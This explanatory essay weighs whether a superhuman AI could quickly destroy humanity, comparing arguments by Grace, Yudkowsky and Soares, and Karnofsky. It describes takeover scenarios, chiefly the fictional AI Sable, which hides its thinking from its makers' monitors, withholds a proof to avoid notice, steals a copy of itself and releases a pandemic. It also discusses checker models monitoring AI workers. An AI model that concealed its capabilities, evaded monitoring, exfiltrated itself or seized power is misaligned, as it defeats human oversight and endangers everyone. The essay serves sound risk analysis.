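# Could a superhuman mind quickly destroy humanity by inventing or planning?

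## The claim, and the words it uses

One step in the argument that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe is the claim that a mind better than any human mind could invent a technology, or carry out a plan, that destroys humanity before anyone can respond. Two earlier steps are that people will build AI systems that pursue goals, and that those goals will conflict badly with what humans want. People could notice, fight and learn from the danger posed by a badly built system that lacked this destructive ability, but they may get no second attempt if a system has it.

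Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) summarizes the claim in a few lines. Grace works at AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-run prospects of AI, and she wrote the essay to list the gaps she saw in the case for existential risk, or "x-risk" (a risk of extinction or of something about as bad). Her summary begins, "Superhuman AI would destroy humanity rapidly." According to the claim, the AI would do this using very great powers in areas such as technology design and strategic scheming. It might have those powers from the start or gain them in an "intelligence explosion", a cycle in which an AI system improves itself and each improved version makes further improvements.

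### Two routes

Grace describes two ways the claim could come true. A system might reach "exceptional heights of intelligence", against which human defences would hardly matter, or "highly destructive ideas" might be available even to "minds only mildly beyond our own".

Writers use the word "superhuman" for very different levels of ability. A *superhuman mind* is a system that outperforms the most capable individual humans across most cognitive tasks; it would beat the leading chemist at chemistry and the leading general at planning a campaign. Grace means something only "somewhat more capable than the most capable human". In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, mean a far more capable machine, one "smarter than humanity collectively" (quoted in Kraus's 2025 review, *The Case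 for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*). Nearly everything that people achieve in organisations lies between those two levels. A *mildly superhuman* mind is somewhat better than the best individual human, but not better than a large organisation or a whole society. It might design aircraft better than any single engineer and still need decades to finish an airliner that a company of thousands finishes in a few years.

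Grace notes an exception in a footnote. Suppose several mathematicians can solve problems of difficulty nine, but none can solve a problem of difficulty ten. Then human society can't solve it either, and the first machine that can is ahead of everyone, though only slightly better than the best human. So it matters a good deal whether developing a lethal idea is more like proving a hard theorem, which one mind may do, or building an airliner, which takes thousands of people and a lot of equipment.

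The two routes also depend on different kinds of facts. The route through great heights depends on how far and how fast AI development goes. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the fight to cavalry from 1825 meeting a modern army, which assumes a lead of two centuries of technology. A mind just past the best human has no such lead when its makers first switch it on. The route through nearby ideas depends on what nature permits and on how close the dangerous possibilities are to what people have already found. Testing an AI system would reveal little about those facts.

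Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart restated the claim in 2024 in AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents*, with a sharper contrast between the two routes. The system must be radically more capable than "humanity in general" on the first route, but only slightly more intelligent than humans "in certain respects" on the second. A system that is brilliant at one science and poor at most other things could qualify for the second route.

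The route through nearby ideas is the more alarming one because it needs no long period of self-improvement, so people may not have years to watch a system improve and decide what to do about it. If a lethal idea lay just past human reach, the first system able to find it might be enough to destroy humanity. Several developers, not just one careful company, would probably have such systems at about the same time. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) records that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models within ten days that month. Human scientists with good software might not be far behind.

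Kraus doubts that a system that was "only moderately superhuman" would find it easy to invent something like the microscopic self-replicating factories in Yudkowsky and Soares's story of an AI takeover. The story involves both planning and inventing. Its fictional AI, Sable, steals a copy of itself, gets access to biology laboratories and starts a pandemic, which is supposed to be possible without true superintelligence. It improves itself into a true superintelligence and builds the factories only afterwards.

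### Where AI stands in late 2026

No system yet fits the definition of a superhuman mind, though AI now works at or above expert level in much of mathematics and programming. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had worked it out with an unreleased version of the company's Claude model. Two organisations behind Lean, a language for checking proofs by computer, certified the proof a day later, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). "I don't think any human was about to find this," the specialist Brian Conrey says in Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery*. On 4 December Forshaw (2026), in *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis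 mean for mathematics?*, reported that the Clay Mathematics Institute was still deciding whether to award its $1 million prize. In programming, Ethan Mollick found Claude Fable 5.2 about as good as a human expert at making a film out of code alone, but in his newsletter One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* he calls such models "jagged" because they still fall well behind people in parts of many tasks. Welingelichte Kringen's *AI maakt nu 41 procent van echte freelanceklussen af* (2026) reports that the same model finished 41.3% of 240 real freelance jobs as well as the freelancers had, against 2.5% for the best model in October 2025, and that programming jobs were among those that often went wrong. The analysts Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, built a deliberately hard test that includes biology, materials science and hardware design, and the best model scored 12%.

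### What counts as destroying humanity, and how fast

Grace leaves "rapidly" and "destroy" undefined, though the answer depends on both. Here, *rapid destruction* means destruction within days to about two years, too fast for societies to notice and organise a response. An attack that overwhelmed every country within a month would count, but a century in which AI-run firms gradually bought up the world's farmland would not. Grace lists that sort of future separately, as one where AI systems slowly gather power and resources until they control what happens. The pace matters because, as AI Impacts argues elsewhere, faster change leaves people less able to understand events, deal with problems as they appear and prepare for the next ones. Even Sable's story is a borderline case by this definition, because the plague goes on for years.

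The gradual version doesn't require a lethal idea, so someone who became convinced that no mind could kill everyone in a month would have good reason to drop the rapid claim but could still accept the gradual one.

"Destroy" can mean at least three things. *Extinction* is the death of every human, which is a very demanding standard. Kraus gives the world's population as 8.3 billion, so a disaster that killed 99 in every 100 people would leave 83 million alive, more than the population of France. It would very likely be a collapse of civilisation, with governments, trade and industry gone and survivors who might or might not rebuild. Presumably many more weapons and plans could cause a collapse than could kill everyone, so evidence that a collapse is possible is only weak evidence that extinction is.

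*Loss of control* is a state in which humans can no longer decide their own future, whether or not they survive. For example, people might live comfortably under an AI administration they could not vote out or switch off. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, whom AI Impacts quotes, describes a milder, earlier stage in which AI advisers and employees make a huge share of business, government and military decisions, and humans do little more than rubber-stamp them.

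A mind could also take control and leave everybody alive. It could do this if it had a *decisive strategic advantage*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term in *Superintelligence* (2014) for a lead in power large enough to dominate all rivals together. A country that could disable every other country's armed forces in one afternoon, with little harm to itself, would have one. A mind without such an advantage might still destroy humanity by releasing something terrible, but gain nothing by it because it would stop running when the power stations failed for lack of staff.

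### One mind or many, able or willing

In the 2024 restatement, the rapid branch concerns "a superhuman AI system", while the gradual branch concerns systems in the plural. The singular may be misleading, because anyone who has the software can run many copies of it. It is better to ask about *cognitive labour*, the total amount of thinking done, which depends on the number of minds, their speed and their quality. A thousand copies of a competent engineer, each thinking ten times as fast as a person, supply roughly as much cognitive labour as ten thousand engineers, though no copy is cleverer than the original. A claim about what one mildly superhuman mind could do is therefore much narrower than a claim about what a data centre full of them could do, and people who seem to disagree about AI are sometimes just talking about different quantities.

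Ability is also separate from motive. AI Impacts assumes a motive: the humans in its argument oppose the system's goals, which gives the system a reason to get rid of them. Kraus also separates whether a hostile AI would succeed from how hard it is to give AI systems acceptable goals, and observes that intelligence is not the same as power. The distinction is useful because a government or cult that obtained an obedient copy of a system able to destroy humanity would have that ability too, and the system's own goals would hardly matter.

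### From an idea to a deed

*Headroom* is the gap between the best human performance at a task and the best performance possible. A better mind helps only with tasks that have headroom. Noughts and crosses has none, since a careful child already plays it perfectly. People learned that mental arithmetic has an enormous amount when they built calculators. AI Impacts concedes that it is an open question how much headroom there is in the tasks that would matter for destroying humanity.

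Other work has to wait on the physical world. The *experiment bottleneck* is the part of a project's time spent building, testing and waiting, which faster thinking does not shorten. Checking the Riemann proof involved almost none of this, because computers could do it within a day. El País' *Cómo evaluar una IA para delegar tareas en empresas de software* describes a biology project that did need laboratory work, which OpenAI and a partner, Onava, presented four days after Alpöge's announcement. A preliminary version of GPT-6.2 proposed small proteins meant to attach to five biological targets connected with cancer and immune disorders, and specialised software helped to complete and select the designs. Of the 322 designs tested in the laboratory, 35 attached to their target. Nobody knew which 35 until the laboratory had made the proteins and measured them. But each target got at least one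 working design, which suggests that good guesses can reduce the number of trials needed, even where laboratory testing is still necessary.

*Tacit knowledge* is skill learned by practice and not fully written down, such as a glassblower's sense of when the glass is ready to work. Grace points to related knowledge held in equipment. A factory's owner benefits from all the thinking its builders did, though the owner may be unable to write that thinking out and a reader of the internet may never find it. A system that learned mostly from text could lack much of this knowledge. It would then have to hire people who have it, work it out afresh, or find a way to do without it.

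Put together, the claim of rapid destruction needs a chain of five links:

1. A lethal idea exists: nature permits some technology or plan that could do it.
2. The mind can find that idea.
3. The mind can make it work without long testing.
4. The mind can carry it out, with whatever materials, money and hands the job takes.
5. Nobody stops it in time.

The claim fails for any one idea if a single link breaks. Suppose, for illustration, that each link has an even chance of holding once the earlier ones have held. The idea then gets through all five with probability 0.5⁵, or about 3%. But the mind needs only one idea that works. With twenty independent candidates, the chance that at least one gets through would be 1 − (1 − 0.5⁵)²⁰, or about 47%. Real candidates would not be independent, since a system without access to a laboratory loses every plan that needs one, and alert defenders would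 spoil many plans at once. The true figure for such a set would probably fall between 3% and 47%.

The later links are harder to defend on the route through nearby ideas. A vastly superior mind might make up for a difficult idea with better design, planning and concealment, but a mildly superhuman one would be only slightly better at these. For this route to work, the idea must therefore be easy to test and carry out, as well as easy to find. The next three sections set out people's positions on the whole claim, and the sections after that examine each link.

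## The case that a superior mind would find a quick way to kill everyone

Yudkowsky and Soares defend the boldest version of the claim. They think a machine far cleverer than people would beat humanity about as surely as a grandmaster beats a beginner at chess, and that people can know this without knowing how the machine would do it.

Their case assumes an AI far more capable than any human. They expect AI to pass through the mildly superhuman range too quickly for that range to matter much, so their case does not depend on a lethal idea just beyond the reach of the best human chemist. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, an essay that sums up the position in ten points, begins with the claim that an AI with a general ability to do science and engineering is "likely to vastly outperform human intelligence immediately (or very quickly)". Kraus lists the book's reasons for expecting such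 a large lead. The switches in a computer chip flip far faster than neurons fire, so a machine might think thousands of times faster than a person. It could also remember more, copy itself in minutes, and find strategies in areas of science that people have not reached.

This argument draws on an older intuition, which Yudkowsky described in *The Power of Intelligence*, an essay on MIRI's website. A brain is three pounds of wet grey tissue that doesn't look dangerous. Five million years ago the successful animals had claws, armour or venom, yet the species that came to dominate them all did so with its brain. Yudkowsky counts charm and skill with people as products of the brain too, so "intelligence" in his argument covers much more than mathematical ability, and a machine that was superb at proofs but clumsy with people would not qualify. The argument depends on this broad meaning, because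 a mind with far more persuasiveness, leadership and business sense, as well as scientific ability, has almost by definition most of what wins conflicts.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom lists six "cognitive superpowers": improving one's own intelligence, strategic planning, manipulating people, hacking, technology research and making money. A machine with the first could use it to acquire the others. Bostrom sketches a takeover in four phases, in which people build the system, it improves itself, it prepares in secret while hiding what it can do, and it acts openly once nobody can stop it. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* cites Bostrom and Yudkowsky as writers who describe an AI rapidly gaining a dominant position over humanity. Bostrom's list is useful because a system could have some of these abilities without the others. If it were the best hacker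 in the world but mediocre at running a factory, a plan that needed both would fail.

### The chess argument

Yudkowsky set out the argument about chess in his 2008 essay *Belief in Intelligence*. Suppose that you, a weak player, are watching Garry Kasparov, a former world champion, play an ordinary grandmaster. If someone asked you to guess the next move, you would choose the best one you could find, whichever man was playing. Your belief that Kasparov is the better player therefore doesn't help you predict his moves, but it does lead you to expect the game to end in one of the vast number of positions in which he has won.

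He also gives a more everyday example, in which a friend drives you to the airport through a city you don't know. You can't predict each turn, but you are confident enough of arriving that you get into the car.

With you as the opponent, the argument goes like this:

1. The other player wants to win, and is much better than you at choosing moves that lead to a win.
2. You can't say which moves it will play. If you could, you would play as well as it does.
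3. So if you can't think of a winning move for it, that is very little evidence that it doesn't have one.
4. You should expect to lose anyway.

If the other player is a superintelligence and the game is a fight for control of the world, the same reasoning implies that humanity should expect to lose, even though nobody can name the weapon. Step 3 is the strongest part. It refutes a common reply to people who worry about AI, which is to ask exactly how a machine would defeat humanity and to feel reassured when they can't answer. Step 4 is harder to apply to a superintelligence.

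### What the argument assumes about the world

Greater intelligence does not guarantee a win in noughts and crosses, where a perfect player can only draw against anyone who knows the basic strategy. Yudkowsky (2015) makes this point himself in *Cognitive uncontainability*, but adds that it holds only while the machine can do nothing except play the game, since a machine that got onto the internet could pay a bystander to punch its opponent.

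A companion entry, *Rich domain*, gives two conditions for a setting where a better mind can surprise us. First, the possible strategies are too numerous and too irregularly arranged for us to search out all the best ones. Second, the known rules don't let us easily show that a given goal is out of reach. The entry ranks settings from noughts and crosses on paper, through chess and Go, up to the human brain, the internet and the real world.

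The real world surely meets both conditions. But that only means that we can't rule out a win for the machine, and the chess argument predicts one. A lottery with a billion tickets offers plenty of choices, and a genius who buys one ticket has the same chance as anyone else. So the argument needs a further premise, which is about the world and not about minds: *there are ways for a machine to defeat humanity, a good enough mind can find one and carry it out, and neither luck nor humanity's head start in people, weapons and factories outweighs that skill.*

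An ordinary chess game doesn't show how much a head start matters, because both sides begin with the same pieces. *Just how good are modern chess computers* compares the chess program Stockfish 17 playing a chess master to the footballer Lionel Messi playing an ordinary twelve-year-old. But according to the same essay, Magnus Carlsen, the strongest human player of recent years, would beat the program if it started without its queen. A newly built AI would start at a much larger disadvantage, since it would have no army or factories and would run on computers that people can switch off.

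The size of the lead matters too. Under the Elo system, which chess players use for ratings, a player rated *d* points above an opponent can expect to score

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

points per game, where a draw counts as half a point. A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 0.64, a lead of 400 gives 0.91, and a lead of 800 gives 0.99. The near-certainty in the argument belongs to the last of these. A mildly superhuman mind would look more like the player with the 100-point lead, who is the favourite but loses often. The chess argument therefore gives little support to the idea that a mind just past the best human could destroy humanity.

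Yudkowsky met a small example of this in March 2016, when AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, played the Go champion Lee Sedol. After AlphaGo's second win, he wrote that its games looked even to human players until it turned out to have won. AlphaGo then lost the fourth game, and Yudkowsky accepted in a note above the post that the way it lost had "at least partially invalidated" what he had written (*Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo’s Wins*, 2016). AlphaGo won the match 4–1, so it was the better player but still beatable.

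In his parable *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*, Yudkowsky mocks people who doubt that a mind could be much better than the best humans. A chess player called Mr Humman reasons that the most important lessons come early, so the stronger Mr Assi can only be slightly better than he is, and he puts his own chance of winning at 40%. A young woman then offers him odds of three to one. By the Kelly criterion, a formula for how much of one's money to stake on a favourable bet, he should stake a fifth of everything he has if he really believes his estimate. The parable is a fair criticism of people who have never tested their own estimate of how good they are. But humanity can't test itself against a superintelligence in a few harmless games, as a chess player can test himself against a stronger opponent in an afternoon.

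The main weakness of the comparison with Kasparov is that machines have no record against civilisations. As one reader pointed out in the comments under *Belief in Intelligence*, people expect Kasparov to win because of his record against other masters. Yudkowsky's example of a friend driving you to the airport shows what would have to replace that record. He says you must know that your friend wants to get you there, plans well enough, and knows the city well enough. For an AI, the equivalent of the city is the whole physical and social world, and much of what people know about it is tacit knowledge that a mind trained mostly on text may not have.

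### Weapons nobody has thought of

The second argument concerns the first link in the chain, whether a lethal idea exists. Suppose that in 1800 a government had asked its best officers and scientists to list every weapon that could threaten the country. They could have listed muskets, cannon, warships, siege and disease, but not the bomber, the long-range rocket, nerve gas or the atomic bomb, which depended on science that nobody had yet done. By 1945 all four existed. Any list of dangers that people draw up today presumably has similar gaps, so adding up the listed risks would underestimate the total risk from a mind with better science than ours.

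Yudkowsky gives the example of people in the eleventh century who wanted a cool house. They might have understood a plan to run river water over its surfaces, but a drawing of an air conditioner would have meant nothing to them, because they lacked the facts that explain why it works. On this view, we might fail to recognise a superior mind's winning plan even while looking straight at it, which is a worse danger than failing to think of the plan ourselves.

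Malo Bourgon of MIRI said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that a superintelligence as far above people as people are above ants could develop technologies we would have a hard time imagining, and would probably have a decisive advantage over everyone else in the world. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research institute Forethought, treats an AI takeover as only one of many challenges, but its list of destructive technologies also includes those "we haven’t yet concretely anticipated".

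The argument is right that a plan covering only the known dangers would leave humanity exposed to others, and nobody can say how exposed. But the officers of 1800 would also have left radar and antibiotics off a list of defences, so we are ignorant of future defences as well as future weapons. The weapons of 1945 also took 145 years of work in laboratories, mines and factories as well as thought, and a mind that did the thinking in a week would still need some of that physical work. None of those weapons could have killed everyone. The example shows that people invent weapons nobody foresaw, but it doesn't show that one capable of killing everyone could be developed within two years.

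Yudkowsky and Soares reply, in effect, that physics is a better guide than any list. In *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, a page of their book's online supplement, they say it is hard to predict a superintelligence's exact technologies, but easier to predict that those technologies would come close to the limits of what is physically possible. That may well be true of a superintelligence with plenty of time and a whole planet's industry, but it tells us less about what a newly built one could do with rented computers and a few helpers.

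### Stories as lower bounds

People who hear these arguments tend to ask for an example anyway. Yudkowsky gives one in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, in which an AI with little more than an internet connection gets an unwitting person to help build its first tools. He calls it his "lower-bound model" because if a human writer can think of a plan that would work, a much cleverer planner could find at least that plan, and probably better ones. The argument therefore still holds if a real superintelligence would do something else.

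One objection is that the plan wouldn't work. Yudkowsky's example relies on molecular machines, and if nobody could build them in the way it requires, the lower bound drops to whatever the next plan on the list could achieve. That might still be a terrible disaster, but most people might survive it.

The supplement defends the book's longer story on similar grounds. In *Why did you pick this setup?*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that every detail in a story about the future is a chance to be wrong, and that they can no more predict the order of breakthroughs than the weather a month from now. They chose a setting close to the present because it was easier to write. They call their story "more plausible, and thus less realistic", since they expect the true future to be full of strange details that no reader would believe. They do claim to know the ending, because "when almost all pathways have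 the same endpoint, that endpoint is predictable."

That sentence repeats the chess argument and needs the same premise. One story can't show that almost all pathways end in the same place. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that ten or a hundred stories would be more convincing, and say they had no time or space to write them. They do sketch other openings. In one, AI progress stalls for years until somebody finds a better algorithm. Another has no breakthrough and no single genius, and AI systems spread gradually through the economy until one day they could cut humans out if they acted together.

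### The story of Sable

In the book's story, a fictional company called Galvanic has just finished training an AI called Sable. Galvanic sets it to work on hard mathematics problems for sixteen hours, using 200,000 chips at once. According to passages from the book reproduced in AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Sable thinks in long strings of numbers, not words, and gets through more than a trillion of them that night. If each string were worth one English word, a person thinking for sixteen hours a day would need 14,000 years to think as much.

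During that night Sable works out how to think in ways that Galvanic's alarms don't catch. It could prove the Riemann hypothesis but decides not to, because a proof would draw attention. Later it steals a copy of itself, gathers money and helpers, and gets into biology laboratories. The disease it releases spreads widely but kills slowly, because Sable still needs people to keep the power stations running. Desperate for cures, people hand it more and more computing power. It uses this to become a true superintelligence, which no longer needs people.

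The steps differ a great deal in how much ability they require:

| Step in the story | Does it need superhuman ability? |
|---|---|
| Hiding its plans from its makers | Not in general, since people hide plans too, but Sable does it while Galvanic monitors its thoughts |
| Stealing a copy of itself | No; skilled human hackers steal closely guarded data |
| Gathering money and helpers | No; fraudsters and cult leaders do both |
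| Causing a pandemic on purpose | Not superintelligence, according to the book |
| Escaping suspicion for years | Yes, unless the investigators are very careless |
| Turning itself into a superintelligence | Yes |
| Building microscopic self-replicating factories | Yes, and nobody has shown that it is possible |

AI in Context retold the story in a 40-minute video and tried to keep the early steps closer to present technology. In the video, Sable reasons in ordinary words and runs as many separate copies rather than as one huge mind. AI in Context concludes that more capable versions of existing systems "might be sufficient" for a dangerous situation.

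The early steps in Sable's story cause a plague and a great deal of theft, and leave the world dependent on Sable, but they don't kill everyone. Extinction comes only after Sable has made itself vastly smarter. If that step failed or took thirty years, the story would be about a catastrophe with survivors. Even at the end, the AI need not intend to kill anyone. On Clearer Thinking, Soares says that if an AI doesn't care about people and uses the world's resources for its own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect."

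### What reviewers accepted and rejected

The book became a New York Times bestseller, according to the introduction to Bateman and Soares (2025) in *Will AI Kill Us All?*, and many of its critics accepted more of it than one might expect. *AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent* calls the arguments on both sides bad and says, in particular, that the book's argument from evolution implies the opposite of its conclusion. It still concludes that AI will probably kill or disempower everyone unless people design AI not to or never build it.

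Kraus grants that a superintelligence could speed up research enormously and that even a small chance of extinction is too high, but he rejects the claim that extinction is inevitable. He argues that people could strengthen the obstacles that Sable overcomes. AI companies could guard their systems better, laboratories could tighten their security, and cheap AI models could check everything a more powerful system writes for signs of malice. There might also be billions of other capable AI agents by then, many of them opposed to any one system taking over.

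Yudkowsky and Soares answer that nobody would know how to keep those other agents on humanity's side, and that the agents could strike a deal among themselves and leave people out. Kraus replies that people may not need perfect control over the agents to prevent a conspiracy of that size. Yudkowsky and Soares concede more about better defences. In the supplement, their answer to *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?* begins "We can hope so" and mentions checks on orders for synthetic DNA and a large effort to secure the internet, though they think humanity is terrifyingly unprepared now. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, they also concede that even very fast minds must sometimes wait for results, but they expect this to slow an AI much less than most people suppose.

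Other critics dispute the comparison with games. *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* argues that games such as Go and Diplomacy are built to reward strategic reasoning, while real-world power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work with you. Yudkowsky's broad definition of intelligence covers some of that power, because a persuasive machine could win trust. But it doesn't cover the authority of an office, such as a president's, which a machine would have to take over or borrow.

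The most awkward objection is that nobody can test the claim that a superintelligence "would find a way". The hostile essay *Doomer-Described Artificial SuperIntelligence is an Anti-Science Pseudo-Religion* argues that "smarter than humanity collectively" has no useful meaning and can't be measured. *The Futility of Intelligence* criticizes people for using "intelligence" as if it explained an AI's advantage, when the word gives them no new predictions.

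Yudkowsky answered this in 2008, long before the book. He wrote that his belief about Kasparov is testable because a draw or a loss would count against it. That is a good answer for chess. The matching prediction about humanity is also falsifiable in principle, but if it is true, testing it would kill the people running the test.

As another sort of test, the supplement invites unpersuaded readers to write their own detailed story of how things go. It reports that optimistic stories tend to make the AI "unrealistically easy to align" or "unrealistically powerless". The second complaint assumes the point in dispute, because someone who doubts that a clever machine could quickly overpower the world will naturally write a story in which it can't.

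People can test parts of the claim without risking human extinction. They can set AI systems against skilled humans in settings with many options, give the humans more money and equipment, and see how large a disadvantage better planning can overcome. For the part about inventions, Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* proposes choosing one technology and defining it exactly, stating how many AI workers there are, how fast they think and what equipment they have, and then estimating how long they would take to develop it. The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, but critics could at least say which number looks wrong and why.

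## The case that numbers and speed would do what one clever mind could not

Epoch AI's proposed estimate begins with the number of AI workers, and some people think most of the danger lies in that number. In their view, AI systems no more capable than a skilled person could defeat humanity without needing a brilliant idea, if there were enough of them and they thought fast enough and acted together.

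Holden Karnofsky made this argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), a post on his blog Cold Takes. He uses "defeat" to mean that AI systems could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone, so his claim covers loss of control as well as extinction. He asks readers to imagine a huge, fast-growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down our civilisation using only the internet. He argues that if this would worry us, a similar population of AI systems without bodies should too.

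### The copying argument

Such a population could appear very quickly because training an AI model takes far more computation than running it. Developers train a model once, adjusting its internal numbers until it does its tasks well. Karnofsky compares this to the money Microsoft spent developing Windows, which far exceeds the cost of running Windows on one computer. When training ends, the owner of the machines can use them to run many copies of the finished model.

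If training takes *T* operations (single additions or multiplications) and one copy needs *r* operations per second, the same amount of calculation buys

*T* / (*r* × 3.15 × 10⁷)

years of one copy's work, since a year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds.

Karnofsky takes his figures from a report by Ajeya Cotra. He assumes that human-level AI arrives in about 2036, as a single system that can do anything a person can do when working remotely from a computer. Training the system takes 10³⁰ operations, and running a copy takes 10¹⁴ per second. With the same amount of computing as training took, the owner could run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years, or run 300 million copies for a year. If training took only four months, the same machines could run 900 million copies for four months.

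Three hundred million copies would be more than a thousand times the staff of Google and about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies also wouldn't sleep, whereas someone who works 2,000 hours a year works less than a quarter of the time, so the copies would work as many hours as about 1.3 billion people. They could earn money to rent more computers and look for ways to run more copies on each one, and Karnofsky thinks this could quickly bring their number into the billions.

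His figure for running a copy is a tenth of Cotra's central estimate. Her estimate, with the same training run, would give 30 million copies, still a very large workforce.

### The same sum with figures from 2025

Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025), in Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, tried a similar calculation for a real company. They estimated that OpenAI's models could produce about 19 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours produces about 240,000 tokens, so OpenAI's output would match that of 80 million workers.

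But a model may need more tokens than a person to do the same job. On programming tasks that take a person an hour, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens. At that rate, OpenAI could run only 2.4 million to 24 million AI workers. Denain and colleagues combined the two methods and estimated 7 million, with a 90% chance that the true figure was between 400,000 and 300 million.

The same figures can go into Karnofsky's formula. Suppose training takes 10²⁷ operations. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month scenario of how AI might overtake people, gives that figure for a leading company's public model of late 2025.

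| Step | Most favourable case | Least favourable case |
|---|---|---|
| Operations for GPT-5 to produce one token | 100 billion | 600 billion |
| Tokens that 10²⁷ operations buy | 10 quadrillion | 1.7 quadrillion |
| Tokens for a day of human work | 240,000 | 8 million |
| Years of human work, at 250 days a year | 170 million | 830,000 |

Even these figures are somewhat high, because chips do less useful calculation when they run a model than when they train one. Denain and colleagues assume that running a model uses 5% to 30% of a chip's capacity. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to *AI 2027*, assumes 40% for training. On those assumptions, the same machines would do between an eighth and three-quarters of the work in the table.

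The answer is uncertain by a factor of several hundred, but Karnofsky's main point still holds. Anyone who can afford to train such a model can also run a workforce at least as large as a big company's.

The figure of 7 million workers for 2025 applies only to tasks that GPT-5 can do, and GPT-5 cannot do many of the jobs involved in running a business, let alone a war. Newer models still need a lot of help. The investor Tunguz, writing about figures that OpenAI published in September 2026, notes that people had to step in on over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its AI agents completed successfully. The copying argument works at full strength only if one copy can replace one person, because copying a model does not give it abilities it lacks.

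### What copies have that human groups lack

Speed would be the most obvious difference between a group of copies and a human organisation of the same size. *AI 2027* describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, that by September 2027 is running 300,000 copies of its best model at about 50 times the speed of human thought. At that speed, each copy does about a year of thinking every week. Together the copies do as much thinking as 15 million people working the same hours, and according to Dean this takes only about 6% of the company's computing power.

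Running copies faster reduces their total output, though. Dean calculates that a company with a thousand specialised chips of a kind he expects in 2027 could run either 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second each, or 1,000 copies at 1,350 each. The fast copies are 30 times as quick, but together they produce less than a tenth as much as the slow ones. A planner who needs an answer within the hour might still choose the fast copies, but someone with ten thousand separate problems to solve would choose the slow ones.

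A new copy also starts with everything the original knew when it was copied, whereas a company that hires 10,000 engineers has to train each of them. Denain and colleagues point out that if millions of copies could learn on the job and share what they learned, they would build up knowledge much faster than people do. That might even include tacit knowledge, such as a surgeon's skill, which takes people years of practice to acquire. If one model somehow acquired that skill, it could pass it on to others as a file.

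Copies of one model might also share the same aims, because they have the same training. A human conspirator has to recruit people with their own families and fears, and any one of them may go to the police. In *AI 2027* the staff stop talking about individual copies and say "Agent-4 thinks that", as if the collective were one person.

A reader might object that the number of copies matters less than it seems, since identical minds share their mistakes. If the original can't see the flaw in a plan, the 300,000th copy probably can't either. Sameness can also help the people in charge. OpenBrain's safety team gives a copy a problem, wipes its memory, gives it the same problem in different words and checks whether the two answers agree. The team couldn't do this with a human employee, who would remember the first interview.

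Numbers alone also have a fairly modest effect in the scenario. In March 2027 OpenBrain has 200,000 copies of an earlier model working at 30 times human speed, which *AI 2027* counts as equal to only 50,000 of the best human programmers at that speed. They make the company's progress on algorithms four times as fast. Each extra programmer adds less than the one before, and the company's computers still have to run the experiments, so the experiment bottleneck applies even in a field that needs no laboratory.

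### Whose computers, and whose orders

Unlike the people on Karnofsky's other planet, who own the place where they live, AI copies would start on machines owned by the people they were trying to defeat, and those people could switch the copies off.

Ownership of computing power is also more scattered than the copying argument suggests. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), much of the world's AI computing power goes to other work, such as running lesser-known language models or models for biology and robotics. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* adds that some developers mainly rent their machines from other companies. A model that controlled its developer's every decision might therefore still run on machines that another company owned.

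Karnofsky accepts that the threat of a shutdown would hinder the copies, but doesn't find it very comforting. He thinks they could get property through human allies, or deceive a company into believing that its servers were busy with its own work. A very large population of copies might need only a modest amount of space. He also doesn't think it would be safe to run only a few human-level systems. He describes that situation with a phrase from the researcher Carl Shulman, "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks," because a system that escaped could use the remaining computers.

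These are reasonable possibilities, but Karnofsky gives no numbers for them, though he does for the copying. He also assumes that people keep building AI systems that coordinate to overthrow them. His calculation therefore measures how much thinking AI could do, but not how much of it would go into an attack.

Grace objects to that gap. She says the usual argument doesn't address how much thinking AI would do, which is an empirical question. If all AI systems together were only slightly more capable than the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann, they probably couldn't take over the world. If they were as capable as a million of today's civilisations, they probably could. Karnofsky's 300 million copies could do vastly more thinking than one genius but would equal only a fraction of a single civilisation, so someone could agree with Grace about both extremes and still be unsure about his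 case.

Grace adds that only some of this thinking would go toward any goal, only some of that toward the systems' own goals, and only some of that toward seizing power, so the fractions multiply. Suppose 7 million AI workers spend 1% of their effort on their own goals, and a tenth of that goes into a plot to seize power. The plot would have the equivalent of 7,000 full-time workers, about as many as a medium-sized company has. With 300 million AI workers, it would have 300,000. Grace thinks that if the share stayed small for decades while the total grew, people would gain long experience of dealing with AI systems that tried to seize power.

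Companies can also try to keep the share small. Dean expects the leading developer to spend 2% to 4% of its computing power on cheaper models that check about half of everything the main models read and write. The result depends on how well the checking models can spot a plot and whether they would report it.

### A slow build-up and a sudden end

People who hold this view generally concede that the danger would take time to build. Karnofsky expects companies to use AI systems throughout the economy because it is profitable, and he guesses that some warning signs will appear along the way. For example, a few systems might get caught stealing or lying.

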